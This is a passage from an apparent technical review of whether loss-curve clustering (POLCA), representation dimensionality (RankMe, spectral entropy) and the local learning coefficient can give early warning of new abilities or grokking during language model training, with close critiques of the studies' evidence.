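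The gap in purity between 0.514 and 0.973 overstates what the Hessian contributes. Plain loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives a new set for each direction, and the table reports the best one. Random directions reach 0.902 with the same number of attempts, so most of the gain comes from splitting the loss and making many attempts. But random directions reveal almost no hidden breakthroughs, while the standard basis reveals them in more than a third of clusters. An early-warning system would most need to detect these late, hidden changes, and finding them seems to depend on directions taken from the training run itself.

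Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Nobody has a list of the skills involved in predicting Wikipedia, so the researchers labelled the clusters by grammar. A cluster counted as having a simple label if one or two parts of speech described at least 70 per cent of its examples at some position. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one such cluster. One of these clusters contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways, and such movements partly cancel in an average. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking phrases that do something else, such as continue a list.

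These clusters are plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for addition. The researchers refined the labels by hand, and the result of 22 out of 26 would be more informative if we could compare it with the same count for random groups of tokens. The labels also cover only grammar and particular words, so a cluster of tokens that share a piece of reasoning would go unrecognised.

### Could POLCA run on past checkpoints alone?

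POLCA can't forecast as it stands because it needs the finished run to find its directions and clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that breakthroughs along a direction may happen far from the step where they sampled it, so a curve that bends at step 2,000 may depend on a direction that nobody could have computed before step 8,000. Both filters also compare the start of training with its end. The researchers chose the clustering settings that worked best on addition, where they already knew which tokens involved a carry.

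A version that used only the checkpoints so far would have to rebuild the basis, the filters and the clusters at each checkpoint, and match the new clusters to the old ones. It would also need an alarm rule fixed in advance. Rebuilding the basis looks feasible. The researchers took a step in this direction by computing the Hessian over a sliding window of checkpoints, but set it aside because the standard basis did better on addition. They don't report how much better.

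It is harder to know what such clusters would contain before a drop, because the method groups tokens by the drops they share. Before the model learns to carry, the tokens that require carrying have high, flat loss curves, but so do many other tokens that the model can't yet predict. Clustering at that point would group tokens by what the model has already learned, and those that depend on the next skill would stay mixed with the other unlearned tokens. The clusters could help forecast the skill only if the tokens that depend on it changed together in some way before their total loss fell. For example, their loss might fall along one direction and rise along another, leaving the total unchanged. POLCA could in principle detect this, but Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report whether projected losses change before the total drops or only at the same time.

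The filters might even discard a precursor. The researchers suggest that up-and-down swings in the loss on some examples reflect competing skills, and that performance on edge cases can swing until the model develops the relevant ability. If so, swings that many tokens share might be an early sign of a new ability. POLCA discards directions that swing without lasting improvement, and over a short history a useful direction might show the same pattern.

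Some changes could be invisible in the loss until they are complete. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn internal features while their performance stays poor, then suddenly master the task. If the loss stays flat while these features develop, no way of clustering loss curves will give advance notice, although splitting the loss by direction might.

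### Borrowing the groups from an earlier run

Another option is to find the groups in a finished run and watch them in a new one. This follows the rule about the past, because the groups exist before the new run starts. It works only if models learn things in a similar order across runs, and Wang and colleagues have some evidence that they do. They trained two models on the same arithmetic task with different mixtures of easy and hard examples, then compared the order in which the models learned 5,955 validation examples. The correlation was 0.87. The order was less consistent for examples learned later, which are the ones a forecaster would be watching for in a long run.

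The same team came closest to using token histories for prediction. They fitted a power law to the loss on each sample of text, extrapolated it, and gave more weight in training to the samples with the largest predicted improvement. After the first 1,000 steps, a 290-million-parameter model trained this way reached a given validation loss about 1.12 times as fast. The extrapolations contain useful information about the near future, but a power law is smooth, so it can't predict a sudden drop. The researchers also fitted the curves offline, to be reused in repeated runs on the same data. They measured the gain in speed but not whether the predicted improvements came when expected.

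Another of their experiments suggests a more active test. They resumed training on the arithmetic task from several checkpoints, each time giving extra weight to examples from one part of the learning order. When they resumed from step 100,000, the extra examples helped most if a reference run had learned them within roughly the next 25,000 steps. Examples that the reference run learned much later helped little. When the researchers put wrong answers on 5 per cent of the data, all of it examples that the reference run never learned, performance hardly changed over the next 10,000 steps.

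So a model seems to benefit from examples only when it is nearly ready for them. A developer could therefore copy a checkpoint, briefly train each copy on more text from one group, and see which group's loss falls fastest. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues works on a similar principle, but it starts from a named task, while this test could use any group of related texts. Wang and colleagues used the effect to speed up training and did not test it as a warning. The test would also require someone to form the groups first, and groups from an earlier run can cover only what that run learned.

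No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run POLCA, or any similar clustering of token losses, on past data alone and scored the resulting alarms. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed POLCA among methods for detecting transitions.

### The cost at scale

Recording per-token loss takes only a forward pass over a fixed text. Splitting the loss by direction takes much more memory and compute. Each direction has as many numbers as the model has weights, so at two bytes per number, 50 directions take up about 1 gigabyte for the addition model and about 700 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The split also requires Hessian calculations.

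The method's other major requirement is frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps and the Wikipedia model every 200, while checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of a Pythia run. The estimate of each loss change assumes that slope and curvature stay roughly constant between measurements, which becomes less plausible as the gaps grow. Measuring during training could avoid saving every checkpoint, but if a new direction were discovered at step 8,000, recovering its earlier curve would require the old weights.

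The researchers name the Hessian and the checkpoints as the two main obstacles to using the method on larger models. They expect a basis that needs less computation to be good enough, because other bases lowered cluster quality only slightly. That is reasonable for cluster purity, but random directions, which needed the least computation of the alternatives they tested, lost over nine-tenths of the hidden breakthroughs.

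### Tokens that need several skills, and skills that no token needs

Tokens that depend on several skills can behave in two ways. In the polygenic picture of Michaud and colleagues, each skill improves the prediction a little, so the token's loss falls in several small drops for POLCA to separate. In part of their theory, Wang and colleagues make the opposite simplifying assumption that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned everything it requires, so its learning time is that of the slowest component. A three-part calculation fits this second picture. A model that has learned two parts may still get the answer wrong, and its loss on the answer may hardly change until it learns the third.

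Early warning is much harder in the second case, because the token itself shows no advance sign. The component skills might show up on other tokens that need only one of them, and an observer who knew how the skills fit together could infer that the combination was close. But the clusters don't show how skills fit together. The quantization model doesn't either, since it treats skills as independent, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network of interdependent skills might be more realistic.

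Rare skills are hard to detect for a simpler reason. HDBSCAN needs a minimum number of tokens to form a cluster, which Kangaslahti and colleagues set at 150 of the 5,000 addition tokens and 300 of the 12,600 Wikipedia tokens. A skill that matters for 0.1 per cent of text would affect only about 13 of those Wikipedia tokens, too few to form a cluster. Collecting 300 would require a sample of about 300,000 tokens, which is manageable for plain loss. A skill that matters for one token in a million would require a sample of about 300 million.

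If a skill doesn't help a model predict a kind of text, measuring the loss on more of that text won't reveal the skill. The ability to find flaws in an unfamiliar program may not affect the loss on encyclopedia articles, and the ability to carry out a long plan may show only when the model acts.

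## Does a change in effective dimensionality come before a new ability?

If some abilities don't affect the loss until they are complete, we may have to look for signs of them inside the model. A transformer represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, which it revises from layer to layer. These representations could vary in as many directions as the list has entries, but often most of the variation lies along a few. Effective dimensionality is the number of directions in which the representations vary substantially. Measuring it requires only a checkpoint and some text, so in its basic form it is a task-agnostic signal.

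### Counting directions

The usual measure comes from *RankMe* (2022), which proposed it for comparing encoders trained without labels. The first step is to run the model on many inputs and stack the resulting representations in a matrix, one row per input. The singular values of that matrix measure how strongly the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to one, and then

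RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. With four equal shares of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 and RankMe is exactly 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and RankMe is about 1.18. Counting the non-zero directions would give 4 in both cases.

Some researchers calculate the shares from the singular values, and others from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values once the data are centred. Squaring gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a RankMe of about 3.4 by the first method and 2.3 by the second, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) computes both and treats them as separate measures. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural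 Networks* (Wang, 2026) uses "effective dimensionality" for a different quantity, an exponent that describes how far disturbances spread among a network's gradients as the network gets larger.

*RankMe* recommends comparing rank only between runs of the same method, because other things also affect performance. Later work on language models supports that caution. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured the effective rank of the matrix that converts representations into predictions. Loss on unfamiliar kinds of text closely followed loss on familiar text, but had no consistent relation to this rank. A forecaster therefore has more reason to track changes in the measure within one run than to interpret its level.

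### Three phases under a falling loss

It does move, and in a surprisingly regular way. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed RankMe from covariance eigenvalues for checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They used thousands of passages of web text and took the last layer's representation of the final token in each. While the loss fell almost steadily, RankMe went through three phases:

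1. It collapsed early on, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Models at this stage produced repetitive text that took little account of the context.
2. It then grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short word sequences in the training data, and this match peaked towards the end of the phase.
3. Finally it shrank again, as variation became concentrated in the dominant directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during this phase and began suddenly.

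Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout the second and third phases.

The turn from expansion to compression coincides only roughly with improvement in factual question answering, which limits its use as a warning, and Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". Their explanation of the phases also makes them less useful as a warning. They reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model that shared two features with language models: some tokens were much more frequent than others, and there were fewer dimensions than tokens in the vocabulary. The model separated the frequent tokens first, its representations expanded, and it then reused the dominant directions to fit in the rare tokens. Removing either feature eliminated the compression phase. If the phases come from such general conditions, almost any language model will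 go through them, whichever abilities it later gains.

A whole run also has only a few such turning points, but it may contain hundreds of transitions. A single new ability might change RankMe too little to detect. Suppose a model has a RankMe of 100 and learns something that adds one new direction with a thousandth of the total. RankMe rises to about 100.3, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The average loss has the same problem. Li and colleagues also found that the directions that matter for a task need not be large. Keeping only the ten largest directions in Pythia-1B reduced its accuracy on SciQ from 84 to 23 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. Removing those ten and keeping the rest left accuracy at 85 per cent.

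The direction of change isn't a dependable sign of progress either. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the stages after pretraining. RankMe rose steadily while the model learned from example answers and from human preferences between answers, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After that last stage, the model solved more mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts, but fewer when given 256. A monitor would need a different baseline for each stage.

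An earlier paper, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, hints that dimensionality and new abilities are connected. It tracked an estimate of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring points, during the training of BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words. This dimension declined for most of training and fell steeply just before the models formed attention heads that follow grammatical relations. It then rose until the models began to do well on difficult grammar tests. However, the researchers described this pattern after they knew when both changes had happened, and their averages come from three runs.

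### A collapse before every hard task

Billa tested whether changes of this kind come before new abilities by training six small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a bit string, adding, finding remainders and multiplying, each at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as acquired once accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. The models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model.

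Billa computed RankMe separately for each task, using the singular values of the last layer's representations of 200 examples. It fell sharply between steps 200 and 1,000 for every task in every model, then recovered. The lowest value depended on the task. For remainders, it was about 2 at every model size, which fits the rotation about a circle that Nanda and colleagues found, since a circle needs two dimensions. For multiplication, it was higher in larger models.

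Billa compared RankMe with four other measures in the smallest model, using the eight combinations of hard task and level that this model acquired:

| Measure | What it captures | Changed before acquisition | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions used by the representations | 8 of 8 | Clear fall and recovery |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Sharpest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | Swings widely between checkpoints |
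| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the loss landscape | No distinct event | Early peak, then steady decline |

RankMe was also among the fastest to compute, at about one second per checkpoint, compared with 85 seconds for gradient effective rank. Billa tracked only RankMe across all six model sizes. On addition, remainders and multiplication at the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its lowest point before the model learned the task, whatever the model's size. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same result in all 54 cases.

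For the other five tasks, which Billa classes as easy, the collapse gave no usable warning because the models often learned them while it was happening. The early value of RankMe separated easy tasks from hard ones about 93 per cent of the time, but within either class it predicted the order in which the models learned the tasks no better than chance.

Billa then turned to three Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. RankMe fell by 50 to 90 per cent on all seven of the standard benchmarks, reaching its lowest point between steps 32 and 256. The fall provided no advance warning on any of them, which Billa attributes to the benchmarks being easy for models of this size. Billa therefore screened seven more benchmarks for one that the largest model learned late, and chose logical deduction, in which a model must work out the order of several objects from clues. On these prompts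 RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000, the end of the run. Billa puts the gap between the geometric change and the ability at about 49,000 steps, apparently counting from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24 per cent accuracy. By the 50 per cent standard that Billa applied to the small models, the gap would be about 142,000 steps.

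### Would any early event have passed?

A gap that long is suspicious because the collapse happens within the first few hundred steps of every run, so it comes before anything the model learns later. In the small models, the earliest of the 18 hard acquisitions at the middle level came at step 2,600. An alarm set for step 1,000, without looking at the model, would also have preceded all 18, so RankMe's perfect score is no better than a fixed alarm's. Two noisy measures also scored eight out of eight, which suggests that the test was easy to pass.

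Billa divided the tasks into hard and easy by when the models acquired them, which adds to the problem. Hard tasks are the ones that took thousands of steps, so an event before step 1,000 precedes them almost by definition. Choosing logical deduction has the same weakness, since Billa selected it for appearing late. Nobody could know in advance whether an unspecified ability would fall in the class that gets a warning.

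The perfect score depends on which levels Billa counts. When he includes all three, the rate for hard tasks drops to 89 per cent in the models with 25 and 85 million parameters, with one exception among nine in each. The exception was probably one-digit multiplication, which these models acquired by steps 900 and 500, around the time of the collapse.

A useful warning would also have to be absent when the ability never comes. Billa's experiments include two clear cases in which RankMe collapsed but the ability never came. The smallest transformer never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, though its RankMe on multiplication collapsed as it did in the other models. Pythia-410M never mastered logical deduction. Its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent around step 100,000 and then fell to 4 per cent. RankMe on the deduction prompts had collapsed at step 32 in this model too, to a floor of 6.8, compared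 with 7.8 in the larger model that did improve. Billa writes that task-specific RankMe can show whether a capability is coming, though not when. These two cases count against the claim that it can show whether one is coming.

The ranking of the seven benchmarks by RankMe was almost the same in the smallest and largest Pythia models at 71 of 72 checkpoints. Billa presents this similarity as an advantage, since it means researchers can use a small model to predict the geometry of a large one. It is a drawback for forecasting abilities, because curves that look alike in a model that acquires a skill and one that doesn't can't distinguish the two. Baherwani and colleagues point out that the random seed alone can determine whether a model gains an ability, so a collapse that happens under every seed can't predict which seeds will succeed.

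The collapse has little to do with particular abilities, and one possible cause is the training schedule. Li and colleagues saw the collapse while the learning rate was rising, and in Billa's small models the learning rate rose for exactly the first 1,000 steps. In all 32 cases Billa checked, the collapse was strongest in the layers nearest the output. Billa suggests that these layers adapt first because they receive the strongest gradients, which would happen whatever the task.

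Another of Billa's experiments gives better evidence of hidden progress, though it too needs a named task. At each checkpoint, Billa trained a simple classifier to read the correct next token from the model's representations. The classifier often succeeded before the model could give correct answers. For two-digit addition in the smallest model, the classifier was right on 75 per cent of tokens at the last checkpoint before acquisition, while the model got 43 per cent of whole answers right. Part of that gap comes from all-or-nothing scoring, since 75 per cent on each of three digits gives only about 42 per cent on whole answers. The comparison is more convincing for copying, where the classifier reached 81 per cent while the same model was still at zero.

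Billa's version of RankMe isn't task-agnostic either. It needs 200 examples of an ability, and anyone who has those could test the model on them directly. RankMe on general text doesn't need such examples, but it shows no distinctive change when logical deduction improves. In Pythia-2.8B it fell gradually from 520 to 484 over the last 43,000 steps, while accuracy on deduction was rising towards 50 per cent.

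### Spectral entropy before grokking

Networks that learn a single task offer a cleaner test, because there is only one transition for the geometry to reflect. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, studied grokking in one-layer transformers. Their signal is closely related to RankMe. They take the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues and divide it by its largest possible value:

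H̃ = ln(RankMe) / ln d

Here d is the number of dimensions, 128 in their networks, and RankMe is the version based on eigenvalues. The result lies between 0 and 1. It started at about 0.78 and had fallen to about 0.61 when the networks grokked, which corresponds to a drop from 44 effective directions to 19.

The team used three modular-arithmetic tasks and, in the main experiment, ten random seeds. They defined a collapse as a fall of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. This rule uses only past values, so it can be applied during training. The collapse came before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average, and grokking came at around step 14,360. Unlike Billa's early dip, the collapse varies in timing between runs and stays close to the transition, so it is a more serious candidate for a precursor.

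How much advance warning that lead gives depends on when grokking begins. Truong and colleagues date it to the step at which accuracy on unseen examples reaches 99 per cent, but accuracy starts rising before then. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained almost the same transformer on the same kind of task and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Their networks had already reached about 60 per cent accuracy some 740 to 960 steps before they reached 95 per cent. If the networks of Truong and colleagues improved at a similar pace, the alarm came in the middle of the transition. It would then be a timely way to detect the transition without a test set, but not really a forecast of it.

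Mehendale and Chopra measured the effective rank of the weights instead of the representations, and found that its fall lagged the rise in accuracy. In 29 networks that grokked, the fall was steepest about 900 steps after accuracy had reached 95 per cent. It began earlier, but in 28 of the 29 networks only after accuracy had passed 10 per cent. They attribute a separate, earlier drop to weight decay, which shrinks the initial random weights to 2 per cent of their size by step 4,000. This alone reduces the effective rank of one weight matrix by about 40 per cent, so the earlier drop, like Billa's early collapse, is not a precursor of the new ability.

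Experiments on whether compression causes grokking have given mixed results. Truong and colleagues blended a little of another example's representation into each one, which keeps the entropy from collapsing, and grokking came about 5,000 steps later than it did without blending. As they acknowledge, blending may also slow learning in other ways. Mehendale and Chopra instead forced weight matrices to have low rank from the start, which should have hastened grokking if compression caused it. Limiting one matrix to 32 directions left the average time to grokking almost unchanged compared with a suitable control, and tighter limits made some runs fail. Both results can hold if compression accompanies generalisation without causing it. Compression could still be useful for forecasting in that case, but only if it appears before the new ability.

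Truong and colleagues go further and predict how long a network will take to grok:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H̃ − H̃*)^1.65

H̃* is the entropy at which networks grok on the task. If the current value is 0.1 above it, the formula gives about 5,500 steps. The team reports an average error of about 4 per cent and an average warning of 12,370 steps, but measures them at different points in a run. The error is for predictions made one step before grokking, when predicting that it was about to happen would have been more accurate. The warning is counted from when the prediction first comes within 20 per cent of the truth, which nobody can recognise until the run has grokked. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives roughly 13,300 steps, close to the average grokking time of the runs used to fit it. Part of its early accuracy may therefore come from being fitted to how long such networks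 usually take. For a single run, the team puts the uncertainty at about 6,000 steps either way.

False alarms are a problem here too. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, on modular addition. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in any transformer that grokked, yet its accuracy on unseen examples stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They conclude that the collapse is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. Other spectral measures that need no labels have also been unreliable. Mehendale and Chopra measured how closely the weights resemble regular waves, as they do in networks that have grokked. The resemblance increased before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also increased in all seven that never did. Xu tracked the share of variance in the weights along a single direction. This share began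 to fall before grokking in modular arithmetic and in a bracket-matching task, but on SCAN it kept rising through the transition. Howe dropped a label-free spectral probe after it failed a test fixed in advance.

### What the threshold costs

H̃* differs between tasks, from 0.589 for multiplication and subtraction to 0.605 for addition and 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects. Truong and colleagues obtained each value by averaging the entropy at the moment of grokking, so nobody can calculate it for a new task without first training networks on that task until they grok. Because H̃* is an average, some runs can also grok before their entropy falls that far. In three of the five runs that they repeated for a closer look, the network grokked while its entropy was still above 0.609, the threshold from the main experiment.

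Borrowing a threshold from another task can lead to large errors. Suppose someone applied the threshold for addition to a network learning permutations. When that network grokked, at an entropy of 0.655, the formula would still predict a wait of about 1,700 steps, although these networks took only 4,380 steps on average to grok. The rule based on a sudden fall of 0.05 doesn't need this threshold, but on permutations it gave early notice in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the short training time, which left little room for a 1,000-step window.

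They suggest calibrating the threshold with a short pilot run, which is reasonable for someone who plans to train many networks on one known task. But nobody can do a pilot run for an ability that hasn't been specified, and in a language model the same entropy would also reflect everything else the model was learning at the time.

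## Does the learning coefficient give advance notice, or only mark changes as they occur?

RankMe measures how many directions a model's representations use, which might not change even if the network rearranges its weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) instead measures how freely the weights can move before the loss gets worse. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same predictions. Like RankMe on general text, the LLC requires only a checkpoint and some ordinary text.

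### How quickly the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose the loss has a local minimum at the weights w*. Consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC and c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number that is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. Three simple loss functions give different values of λ:

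- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁² and a second weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.
- If there is one weight and the loss is w⁴, the region is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

When ε falls to a sixteenth, the disc's area also falls to a sixteenth, the strip's area falls to a quarter, and the interval's length falls to half. A lower LLC means that the weights can move more without harming the predictions, which researchers call greater degeneracy. Each weight that the data constrain quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, and an unused weight adds nothing, so the LLC is roughly half the number of weights that the model effectively uses.

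Steepness does not affect λ. For a loss of 100w², the interval is ten times narrower than for w², but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is 1/2 in both cases. The Hessian does depend on steepness, but unlike λ, it cannot distinguish the minimum of w⁴ from an unused weight, because it is zero for both.

### What the estimator does

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, start at a checkpoint w* and take a few hundred or a few thousand small steps through weight space. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards w* and random noise. The aim is to visit weight settings with probability

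p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − ½ γ ‖w − w*‖²)

and the estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

Here ℓ is the loss on n examples, β controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and γ is the strength of the pull back to the checkpoint. In a very degenerate region, the sampler can move far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. In an ordinary quadratic valley without the pull, each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives the required 1/2.

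The settings affect the answer, however. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out that in a quadratic valley with the pull included, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to about 22 and γ to about 100, so a direction with a curvature of 1 adds only 0.09 to the LLC estimate instead of 0.5. A direction with much higher curvature adds nearly 0.5. The estimate therefore depends on curvature, even though the LLC itself doesn't.

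A more serious difficulty is that the theory assumes the checkpoint is at a minimum, which is rarely true during training. If a point with lower loss is nearby, the sampler can drift towards it, and the average sampled loss can fall below the loss at the checkpoint. The estimate is then negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. For a single weight with a curvature of 1 and the settings above, a checkpoint 0.5 away from the minimum gives an estimate of about −0.8, although the correct value is still 0.5. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training once the pull was strong enough, but they describe why this works as an open problem.

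Ji and colleagues found that the method failed on Pythia-1B. They tested the sampler on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, using loss on a bracket-matching task. With standard settings, the sampler moved the weights by about three times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, because the sampler was in effect fine-tuning the model on the test. To keep the predictions roughly intact, they needed a γ of about 700,000, but then the loss hardly influenced the samples.

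In another of their sweeps, the pull was very weak, and the whole-model estimate correlated at about −0.99 with the ordinary loss. The sampler usually damaged the model so badly that the average sampled loss was similar at every checkpoint. Subtracting the current loss from this near-constant value gives the loss curve upside down. Such an LLC curve can look informative but adds almost nothing to the loss curve developers already record.

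*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives more encouraging evidence. It used a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight, and compared the resulting LLC estimates with how coarsely a model's weights could be rounded before its loss rose by 0.5 nats. In theory, a model with a higher LLC needs finer rounding. In several Pythia models, the number of rounding levels needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98), although the fit covers only part of each training run. The paper lists its main limitations as sensitivity to the sampler's settings and a likely gap between the estimates and the true values. The sampler's errors depend on the weights and on the distance from a minimum, which both change during training. This matters for a warning system because it would watch for changes in the estimates, and so could tolerate an error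 only if it stayed constant.

### Five stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues followed the LLC in two models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression, which means working out a linear rule from examples in its input. The researchers looked for plateaus, where the LLC curve briefly levels off, and used them to divide each run into stages. They took the idea from a theory of Bayesian inference in which a more complex but more accurate solution can suddenly displace a simpler one as data accumulate. They then searched for changes in each model that matched the stages. The language model had five:

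| Stage | Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come to match the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, while the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gains more from long contexts |
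| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

The regression model first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples in its input (up to step 1,000), then learned to use those examples (up to 40,000). In the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it got worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. The researchers suspect that these unused weights explain part of a striking fall in the LLC. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

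Some of these matches are loose. Some measure could easily change during a stage that lasts thousands of steps, and the researchers chose their measures knowing what Olsson and colleagues had found in similar models. The match at the boundary between LM1 and LM2 is more convincing. Near step 900, the model's predictions were closest to the pair frequencies, and until then removing the position information had made almost no difference. LM1 to LM4 also appeared in all five runs with different random seeds.

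The LLC detects changes that other general measures miss. In the language model, the loss did not clearly show the stage boundaries. In the regression model, the loss showed two of the four boundaries, and the Hessian measures showed only one. Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures such as those of Nanda and colleagues, because it can detect a change before anyone understands the mechanism. Researchers still have to work out the mechanism afterwards, and they did not do so for the last stage of either model.

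### The stages that nobody could explain

The unexplained stage takes up about two-thirds of the language model's run and more than a third of the regression model's. In three of the five language-model runs, the method split LM5 into further stages, but the estimates were so noisy late in training that the researchers drew no conclusions from this. They acknowledge that LM5 may contain developments their measures missed. It could also consist of weight changes that don't affect what the model can do.

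LM5 looks like a false alarm, but nobody can confirm that it is one. The researchers could interpret the induction stages because earlier research on the same kind of network had shown them where to look. Researchers would not have that help in interpreting a new ability in a large model.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is also likely to miss some transitions. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to produce separate stages. A narrow skill that uses few weights would probably leave no visible plateau, for much the same reason that it barely changes the average loss.

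### Could anyone have drawn the boundaries during training?

Howe describes these stages as detected "retrospectively", because the procedure uses LLC estimates from the whole run. The researchers first fit a smooth curve to the estimates. They then compute its slope against the logarithm of training time and mark the points where the slope is zero or close enough. The smoothed value at any step depends partly on later estimates, so the boundary at step 8,500 uses information from after that step. Its position also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic time axis and the tolerance for "close enough". Once someone has fixed these choices, a program can find the stages without further judgment, but it still needs the finished curve.

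Live detection seems possible. A program could fit the curve to past checkpoints only and raise an alarm when the LLC leaves a plateau. If it took 500 steps to recognise the turn at step 8,500, it would raise the alarm at step 9,000. The induction heads would already be forming by then, so the alarm would mark the change as it occurred, but the stage would last another 8,000 steps. Developers could use that time to save more checkpoints and run tests. Noise might trigger many false alarms, though, and Hoogland and colleagues didn't test a live rule.

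The plateaus don't show whether the LLC moves before an ability begins to appear, because the researchers matched each stage to changes that happened during it.

### Does the LLC move first?

Billa saw no distinct event in the local learning coefficient (LLC) before new abilities appeared, and concluded that it tracks transitions but doesn't predict them. The LLC's early peak came at around step 400.

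This is weaker evidence against the LLC than it seems. Billa estimated it only in the smallest transformer and set γ to 10,000, which may have kept the sampler too close to the checkpoint to explore much. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, since one caption describes the LLC as rising in step with accuracy on remainders. Billa may also have judged the LLC more strictly than RankMe. The LLC peaked at step 400, well before the model learned addition, remainders and multiplication at the middle level of difficulty, between steps 5,700 and 6,900, and Billa counted RankMe's collapse as a precursor because it came similarly early. Neither event would give better warning than a fixed alarm, but the comparison doesn't show that only RankMe changes ahead of new capabilities.

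Billa suggests the LLC did worse because it combined tasks that were at different stages of being learned. A language model learns far more than eight tasks at once, so if that explanation is right, the problem would be greater in the models where developers most need a warning.

Grokking is a more favourable case for the LLC, where there is only one transition to find. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained simple two-layer networks on modular addition and estimated the LLC from the training examples alone. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak before the networks generalised, then declined while accuracy on unseen examples climbed. The researchers say that the LLC "tracks" the onset of generalisation, and Billa added the claim that it doesn't predict that onset.

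A peak in the LLC before the transition could be a precursor, but Cullen and colleagues don't test whether it predicts the transition. An observer can recognise a peak only after the curve has turned down, and by then accuracy may already be rising. The average over 100 runs also doesn't show how far ahead the peak comes in any single run, or whether noise would hide it. As a warning, the LLC seems to offer little that ordinary curvature doesn't. A simpler curvature measure, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, also peaked before the transition and closely tracked the LLC until grokking was over. The two diverged only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature began to rise.

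It would also be hard to set an alarm level in advance. Cullen and colleagues derive a reference value for a network that has generalised:

λ = ½ K(3p − 1)

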